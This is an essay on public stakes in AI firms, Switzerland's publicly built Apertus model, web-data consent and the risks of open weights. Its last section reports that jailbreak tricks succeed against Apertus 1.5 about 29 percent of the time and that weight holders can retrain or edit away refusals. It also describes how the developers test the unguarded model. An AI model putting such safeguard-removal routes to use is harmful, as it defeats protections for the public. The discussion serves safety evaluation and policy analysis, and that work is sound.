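Congress created another way to spread share ownership in 2025, when it set up investment accounts for American children. The investor Brad Gerstner had campaigned for them. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and companies and other donors can add to it. The money goes into funds that follow the American stock market, so children own a little of every listed AI company. No one votes the children's shares as a block, and the program gives nothing to adults.

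The public seems to like the most radical version. In a June survey by Verasight, a research firm, nearly seven in ten Americans supported "requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund", as Diamant describes the question. Support was 64 percent when the question named Sanders. Few people have thought much about the issue, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned losses to pension savers. Even more people in the same survey, 81 percent, favoured letting the government block the release of AI systems it considers too risky.

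### Is AI like oil?

The bill rests on the claim that AI is "a public resource" because developers trained it on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. The claim has some merit, since the people who wrote that material got little or nothing for it, and no lab could have built a language model without it.

But nearly every invention draws on public knowledge. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* asks whether the personal computer and the iPhone should have come with wealth funds too. It answers that AI differs because it may take people's jobs, which is a reason to help those people regardless of who wrote the training data. If the public is owed a share for writing that data, people in other countries are owed one too. Most of humanity's writing comes from outside the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population, but Sanders's fund would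 pay only Americans.

Alaska's case is much simpler. The state owned the oil before any company drilled for it, so a royalty is the price of something it sold. Shares in AI companies already have owners, including pension funds and employees, who would surely argue in court that the tax takes their property without compensation.

A government can tax private wealth without having owned its source. Norway gets much of its oil revenue from taxes on companies' profits. The stronger argument for a public stake is therefore that it would act as insurance. If AI makes labour less valuable and AI's owners richer, a household that lives on wages loses, but a share in AI companies would rise in value at the same time. This argument holds regardless of who wrote the training data, and even if the bill's claim about a public resource is wrong.

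Sanders's fund would go against the usual advice to diversify, because it would start with all its wealth in one industry. Norway's fund spreads its money so widely that no single industry can ruin it. That concentration in AI would suit someone worried about losing a job to AI, but not someone worried about an AI crash. OpenAI's mix of AI companies and other firms would be a compromise.

### What would happen to investment

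A one-time tax on existing wealth would do little harm to future investment if investors were sure it would never be repeated, because it cannot change what people have already done to build that wealth. But the Sanders tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for employees. The company would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells new investors $10 billion of shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $110 billion and the fund's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

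Investment from profits or borrowed money doesn't have this problem, because the company issues no shares and the fund bears half of any loss. The rule would therefore be hardest on labs that rely on investors' money. Separating AI from other businesses would create more such labs, because a lab that left Alphabet could no longer draw on Alphabet's search profits.

The $200 million threshold creates another odd incentive. Owners would retain all of a company with $199 million in AI sales but only half of one with $201 million. Many would keep sales just below the threshold or split the business, although the bill counts companies under common control as one.

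Critics who spoke to The Center Square predicted that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved its headquarters but kept the same shareholders or its American management. However, it could not stop engineers from founding their next company in another country. The American Action Forum warns that government directors would slow innovation. For anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, that is partly an argument for the bill, as long as the work doesn't just move elsewhere.

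### A government that profits from AI

A public stake would also give the government a reason to want AI companies to grow. Two percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), so a strict safety rule that cut the company's value would cost the government money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this is the attraction for the labs, which may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. OpenAI's 5 percent offer became public days after the federal government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model.

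Governments sometimes regulate what they profit from. They both tax and restrict cigarettes, and Britain taxes oil but has promoted electric cars. The blog post on OpenAI's offer gives both examples, but its author also thinks the Trump administration became friendlier to Intel after acquiring a stake in the company.

The federal government already takes 21 percent of American companies' profits in tax. If it also owned 5 percent of the shares, it would have a claim on about 25 cents of each dollar of pre-tax profit. With half the shares, the claim would be about 60 cents. The 5 percent stake would change the government's incentives modestly, far less than the 50 percent stake would. Share prices also react on the day a rule is proposed, whereas any loss of tax revenue comes later and is less visible.

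The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still do so with other money. A better safeguard would be to sell the AI shares gradually and invest the proceeds broadly, as Norway did with its oil revenue. Alaska's budget now depends more on the world's stock markets than on oil royalties. A diversified AI fund would likewise give the government less reason to protect AI companies, but each share sold would also mean one fewer vote in them. A fund should therefore diversify if its purpose is revenue, but control requires large stakes in a few companies.

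Citizens would have a conflict of interest too. If a slowdown halved the companies' value, each American would lose $510 a year on the Sanders figures. The economist Charles Jones's estimate of how much people value avoiding a risk of death implies that a slowdown would be worth that loss if it cut people's yearly risk of death by just 0.005 percentage points. But voters may give the loss more weight, because they would notice a smaller cheque immediately and would never see the catastrophe that a slowdown had prevented. Alaska's legislators evidently believe that cheques matter to voters in an election year.

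### Could a public shareholder slow the race?

A public fund that held non-voting shares in AI companies would not slow them down, just as the herd stayed the same size when the village took half of every herder's profit.

Votes could make a difference, because a fund that owns part of every lab doesn't care which one wins. Gan's three racing labs each refuse another month's delay unless it removes at least 8.25 percent of hazard. Now suppose that the managers of each lab try to maximise everything their shareholders own in all three labs, and that a public fund holds a share w of each. The private owners hold shares in only one lab. On Gan's figures, the threshold becomes

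(0.75 + 7.5 × (1 − w)) / (1 + 2w) percent.

| Fund's voting share in each lab | Hazard a month's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25% |
| 5% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 2.25% |
| 100%, the same as a common rule | 0.25% |

Public ownership of half the shares would remove most of the incentive to race, while a 5 percent stake would remove hardly any of it. A commission that also cared about the lives of people outside the companies would want to go even slower. Its directors would learn how much compute each lab was using for research, which would make it much harder for a lab to speed up in secret.

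The bill would probably lose most of this advantage, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. The clause makes sense in most industries, where a common owner could tell rivals to stop undercutting each other's prices. But speed is one of the main things AI labs compete on, so voting for the same speed limit at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably break the rule. The commission could slow one lab by itself, but in Gan's model that achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down", which would require the bill to include an exception for safety decisions.

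Two kinds of competitor would escape the fund. Foreign developers would keep racing, as they might under any American rule. An American lab that was funded by investors and sold nothing would also escape, because the threshold depends on sales. A lab that wanted to be first to build the most powerful system could therefore avoid the fund by delaying sales.

Commissioners could also use the fund's votes to speed up AI development. A president who wanted to beat China whatever the risks could nominate people who agreed, and they would control half the votes in every large American lab. The limits on dismissing commissioners offer some protection, if the courts uphold them. Congress could instead limit the speed of development by law and give the fund no votes. That would separate control of the dividend from control of the safety rules, although the legislators who wrote the rules would still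 have to explain any smaller payments.

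## A publicly built model: Apertus and the shared data it rests on

The Sanders bill would give the public a half stake in the companies that build AI. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) instead used public money to build their own language model, Apertus (Latin for "open"), which they released in September 2025. Anyone can download it for free, which makes it a public good in the economists' sense. But like every language model, Apertus learned from text that other people wrote, and those people may be losing their reasons to write more.

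### What the Swiss built

The federal government provides most of the funding for both universities and CSCS. The research programme behind Apertus began in late 2023 with about 20 million francs in public grants and more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telephone company, is a strategic partner, according to the Swiss AI Initiative.

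Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

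That is about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations that Vladimir Nesov guessed it would take to match Claude Fable 5.0.

Unlike most companies that publish a model's weights, the Swiss team also published its training code, intermediate versions of the models, a list of the datasets and the charter of principles that guides the models' behaviour. This lets outsiders check whether Apertus learned something from a particular source.

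### Honouring refusals

Website owners use a small file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, what they may take, but the file is only a request. Developers who respect it usually follow the version in place at the time of the crawl, so if a newspaper barred AI crawlers in 2024, articles copied before then may still be in a training set.

The Apertus team applied websites' crawling opt-outs retroactively. It collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. It then went through every crawl since 2013 and deleted any content that those files barred crawlers from collecting. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text.

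Leaving out the barred text seems to have done little harm. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without it. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, though excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

This is still a weak form of consent. Apertus treats a missing file as permission, and only a website's owner can refuse, so someone who posted on a forum has no say. A site that refused in February 2025 did so too late to be excluded from the first version's training data.

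The team also tried to keep the models from reproducing their training text verbatim. The Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of the calculation used to correct the model during training, so it never trains the model to reproduce a whole passage word for word. This prevented verbatim recall even of passages repeated 128 times during training.

### How Apertus compares

A second version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. It can also process images and audio and has an optional reasoning mode. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time set aside for the project at 9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that time would be worth $27 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much about every 20 minutes this year.

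The table gives scores in percent for the larger Apertus models and three smaller competitors, all with reasoning switched off. OLMo comes from Ai2, an American non-profit that also publishes its training data. Qwen comes from Alibaba and Gemma from Google.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
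| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a great deal in a year, but models less than half its size still beat it, even on questions about Switzerland. Its score on graduate-level science questions is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The smaller Apertus model does better against its competitors, and it followed instructions more reliably than any other model of similar size in the comparison.

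These are all open models, and the best closed models are further ahead. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils, Apertus 1.5 scored 22 percent with reasoning switched on. OpenAI had reported about 95 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025, before the first Apertus came out. OLMo 3.1 scored 79 percent on the same test, so being open does not prevent a model from scoring well.

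The larger model also answered about 60 percent of a set of short factual questions incorrectly and 23 percent correctly. Xu and colleagues did not design its final training for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and now do much of the work at the leading AI companies. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduced biases found in large commercial systems, even though its data had been published.

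### Who uses it

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. The Swiss AI Initiative reports that the canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus for in-house translation. The cloud provider Phoeniqs runs Apertus in Zurich and Basel for customers such as banks and health companies that want to keep their data in Switzerland.

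Apertus's largest potential audience comes from Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email. In September 2026, Proton added Apertus to its chatbot, Lumo, making the model available to tens of millions of people, according to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026). Users can choose to share anonymous feedback with the researchers, who had none from everyday use until then. Commercial developers have collected such feedback from millions of users for years.

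But Qwen and Gemma are also free to download, and both are better at most things. Apertus therefore adds little to the world's access to capable AI. Its main contributions are that outsiders can inspect how the developers made it, and that its future does not depend on whether a company still finds it profitable to publish weights. It also gives Swiss students and engineers practice in training large models, which is hard to get outside AI companies.

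### Public computers for everyone else

A country can also offer researchers computing time and let them decide what to build. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and other European countries, owns shares in supercomputers across the continent and has selected 19 "AI factories" to help companies and researchers use them. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on computers that government agencies and companies contribute. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but Congress has never provided close to that much.

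California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law set up a process for designing a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but did not pay for any chips.

The last column of the table shows the estimated time each programme would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. The estimates assume that the programme runs nothing else and that its chips work at 30 percent of their rated speed, close to what the Apertus team achieved on its smaller model.

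| Programme | Capacity | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips | About a year |
| JUPITER, EuroHPC | About 24,000 GH200 chips | Over five months |
| NAIRR pilot, at its start in 2024 | Equal to roughly 5,000 H100 chips | A little over two years |
| CalCompute | None yet | — |

JUPITER could therefore train a large model, but hundreds of other projects would have to wait. The Apertus team had this problem on Alps, where another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks and training had to continue at night and on weekends. A frontier lab also uses much of its compute on experiments that never become products, so the time for one successful run understates the gap. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) warned that rising training costs were already stopping many open developers.

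### Why writers may stop writing

People write for the web partly because others read their work. A news site earns money from visitors, an expert on a forum gains a reputation, and some of Wikipedia's readers become editors or donors. A chatbot that uses their work to answer a question can remove the reader's reason to visit the site.

Suppose ten developers train on a forum, and its new posts are worth 10 a year to each of them. Each can build a chatbot that earns 4 a year by answering the forum's questions, but drives away a tenth of the forum's contributors. A developer that builds one earns 4 and loses 1, because the forum produces a tenth fewer posts to train on. The other nine lose 9 between them. If all ten build one, the forum loses all its contributors, and each developer earns 4 and loses 10. This is very similar to Hardin's pasture, because no developer can save the forum by holding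 back alone.

The example leaves out the public, which may gain. People get faster answers, and many forum questions were repeats. Developers may also need less human writing now, because a model can learn programming or mathematics by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. This method can't teach a model the result of yesterday's election or a newly discovered side effect of a drug, which somebody has to report.

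People still ask these questions, but now in private chats, and the company that runs the chatbot may learn from the exchange. An answer on a forum helped everyone who later searched for it, including rival developers. The shift therefore turns knowledge from a public good into a private one, even if the total amount stays the same.

### What the measurements show

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply AI training data. In about a year, website owners had closed off 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers rarely read, restricted 45 percent of C4.

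Reputable news sites were more likely to block AI crawlers than sites known for misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to almost 60 percent in May 2025, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, reported in early 2026 that 79 percent of about a hundred leading British and American news sites barred at least one crawler that collects training data.

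Some site owners block AI crawlers because they want to be paid, and others because they want to save on servers, so a closed site has not necessarily lost its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Closure most affects developers who respect it. TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge bots, found that 13 percent of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3 percent at the end of 2024. Apertus obeys these files, while a company that copied the web before sites closed can keep using its copy.

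Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined most. It received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014, and about half that in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2025 it received 3,862, 78 percent fewer than a year before.

The site's own problems explain part of the decline. Volunteers had already answered most common questions, and strict moderators drove newcomers away. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then little help. Activity on Stack Overflow fell 25 percent relative to these other sites within six months. Both experienced users and beginners withdrew, and the posts that disappeared were no worse than those that remained. Burtch and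 colleagues (2024) found no such decline in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

Wikipedia's losses are smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It blamed chatbots, search engines that answer questions directly, and young people's preference for video. The decline is hard to measure, because the foundation had just discovered that many apparent readers were bots.

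Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) isolated one of these causes, Google's AI summaries, which appeared in English searches before those in several other languages. They compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and estimated that the summaries cut daily traffic to the English ones by about 15 percent. This is good evidence that AI takes readers away from Wikipedia. It is less certain that Wikipedia will then lose its writers, since most readers never edit.

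Text written by machines may also be lowering the quality of the data that remains. Apertus 1.5 sometimes generates claims that another company made it, which the first version did not do. Xu and colleagues found no such claims in the data for its final training. They suspect the cause is text from other companies' models, either on the web or in worked examples of reasoning those companies published.

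### Paying for text

Large publishers have begun to sell AI companies access to their content. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others were paying for fast, reliable access to Wikipedia, though the text remains free. Licences help keep publishers in business, but the people who wrote Reddit's posts receive nothing. A public lab could not afford many such licences. One year of the News Corp deal costs about twice as much as the Swiss programme's initial grants.

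Courts have so far given writers limited help. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose work it had taken from pirate libraries. But the judge in that case had ruled that training on books a company had bought was fair use, which needs no licence.

Smaller sites need a way to charge without hiring lawyers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, and is testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. This could turn part of the open web into a club good. The system depends on recognising crawlers that pretend to be people, and sites that charge AI companies may also shut out researchers.

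Individual writers could bargain together through two institutions that Garrido-Merchán describes, data trusts and data cooperatives. In a trust, a trustee manages pooled data and must act in the interests of the people it concerns. In a cooperative, members own the data together, as they would a credit union. Either could negotiate for people who would never get an answer from OpenAI on their own. But a developer that trains on trillions of tokens can easily do without one group's blog posts. Trusts are more promising for data that is scarce and hard to copy, such as medical records.

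Charging for access also makes existing text more expensive to use, although using it costs society almost nothing. Economists usually recommend that governments pay for public goods directly. A levy on AI companies could fund journalism, reference works and new data in neglected languages, and the results would be free for Apertus and everyone else to use.

### Is Apertus a commons?

Garrido-Merchán counts an AI institution as a commons only if the community that shares the resource also makes the rules. Apertus gets a mixed result when judged by Ostrom's eight principles.

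| Principle | How far Apertus satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: the developers list every dataset, but anyone may use the model |
| Costs match benefits | Poorly: Swiss taxpayers pay, and users and writers are mostly different people |
| A say for those affected | Poorly: the institutions decide, and website owners can only withdraw |
| Accountable monitoring | Well for the developers, whom anyone can check, but not for users, who can run the model in private |
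| Graduated penalties | Hardly: users accept a policy before downloading, but nobody can take the model back |
| Quick, cheap dispute settlement | Partly: people can send requests about their personal data |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Well: the state pays for the institutions and lets them run the project |
| Small institutions within larger ones | Partly: universities, a computing centre and hosting companies divide the work |

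By this definition, Apertus is closer to a free public service than to a commons. Garrido-Merchán finds that public computing programmes also give users little say, though they are strong on monitoring and official recognition.

Nobody can overuse the weights, so failing some of these tests matters less for them than it would for a fishery. The principles matter more for the things that can run short, which are time on Alps, the researchers' labour and the supply of new writing. Website owners and writers have the strongest claim to a say in how the developers of Apertus use their text. The developers could give them that say by adding representatives of both groups to the body that sets the data rules.

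Apertus does better on another of Garrido-Merchán's tests, which is whether more than one layer of AI is open. Opening only the weights, for example, does not change who holds power if the data stays secret and a few companies own the computers. Apertus has public data, computers, weights and evaluations. It is not completely independent, since Alps runs on Nvidia chips and the team used other companies' models to judge answers during training. But a hospital running Apertus on its own machines would have kept access to its model in June, when foreign users of Fable 5 lost theirs.

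Apertus does not restrain private labs, which can use everything its Swiss developers publish without publishing anything in return. Sharing every finding would slow a race in Gan's model, but only if the leaders shared theirs, and Apertus is too far behind for its published work to erase their lead.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developers ask people to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading Apertus. Anyone who has the weights can then ignore the policy and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even without retraining, harmful requests, including well-known tricks for evading safeguards, succeeded 29 percent of the time against the larger Apertus 1.5 model.

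Xu and colleagues therefore test what the model could do without its safeguards. They edit the weights to remove its tendency to refuse, then ask experts to check whether it would help someone make weapons, break into computers or abuse children. One serious and likely danger would stop a release. They also gave the edited versions to outside evaluators. Although the project is otherwise fully open, they keep the detailed criteria secret because they could help criminals.

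They say that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, Apertus 1.5 scored 56 percent before its final training, compared with 70 percent for Qwen3.5. Someone planning an attack would gain little from Apertus that a better free model does not already provide. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the danger a model adds to what already exists, rather than the total danger, should decide whether developers may publish its weights.

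The argument works for a single release but can fail for a series of them. If each developer may publish a model slightly better than the best one already available, no single release adds much danger, but the models eventually become very dangerous. Seger and colleagues (2023) therefore warned that some future models might be too risky to publish, and proposed other ways to share them. A test of how much danger each release adds would also need a fixed limit on the total danger.

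Open weights also help defenders. Researchers can study Apertus's intermediate versions to find out when an unsafe behaviour appears, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that open models could help organisations resist faster cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Defenders benefit most if they can repair a weakness quickly, as with a software flaw that may take days to fix. No comparable repair exists for the human body if someone uses a model to design a virus.

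Developers can make some misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. A model can still use information that someone supplies in a question, so filtering mainly delays a determined attacker.

The case for publishing Apertus is strong largely because Apertus is not very capable. If Switzerland or a group of countries built a frontier model, it might fail the same tests for release. Those governments could still keep the model in public ownership and offer it to everyone from public data centres without publishing the weights. People in other countries would then have to trust those governments to keep the service running, as they now depend on American companies.
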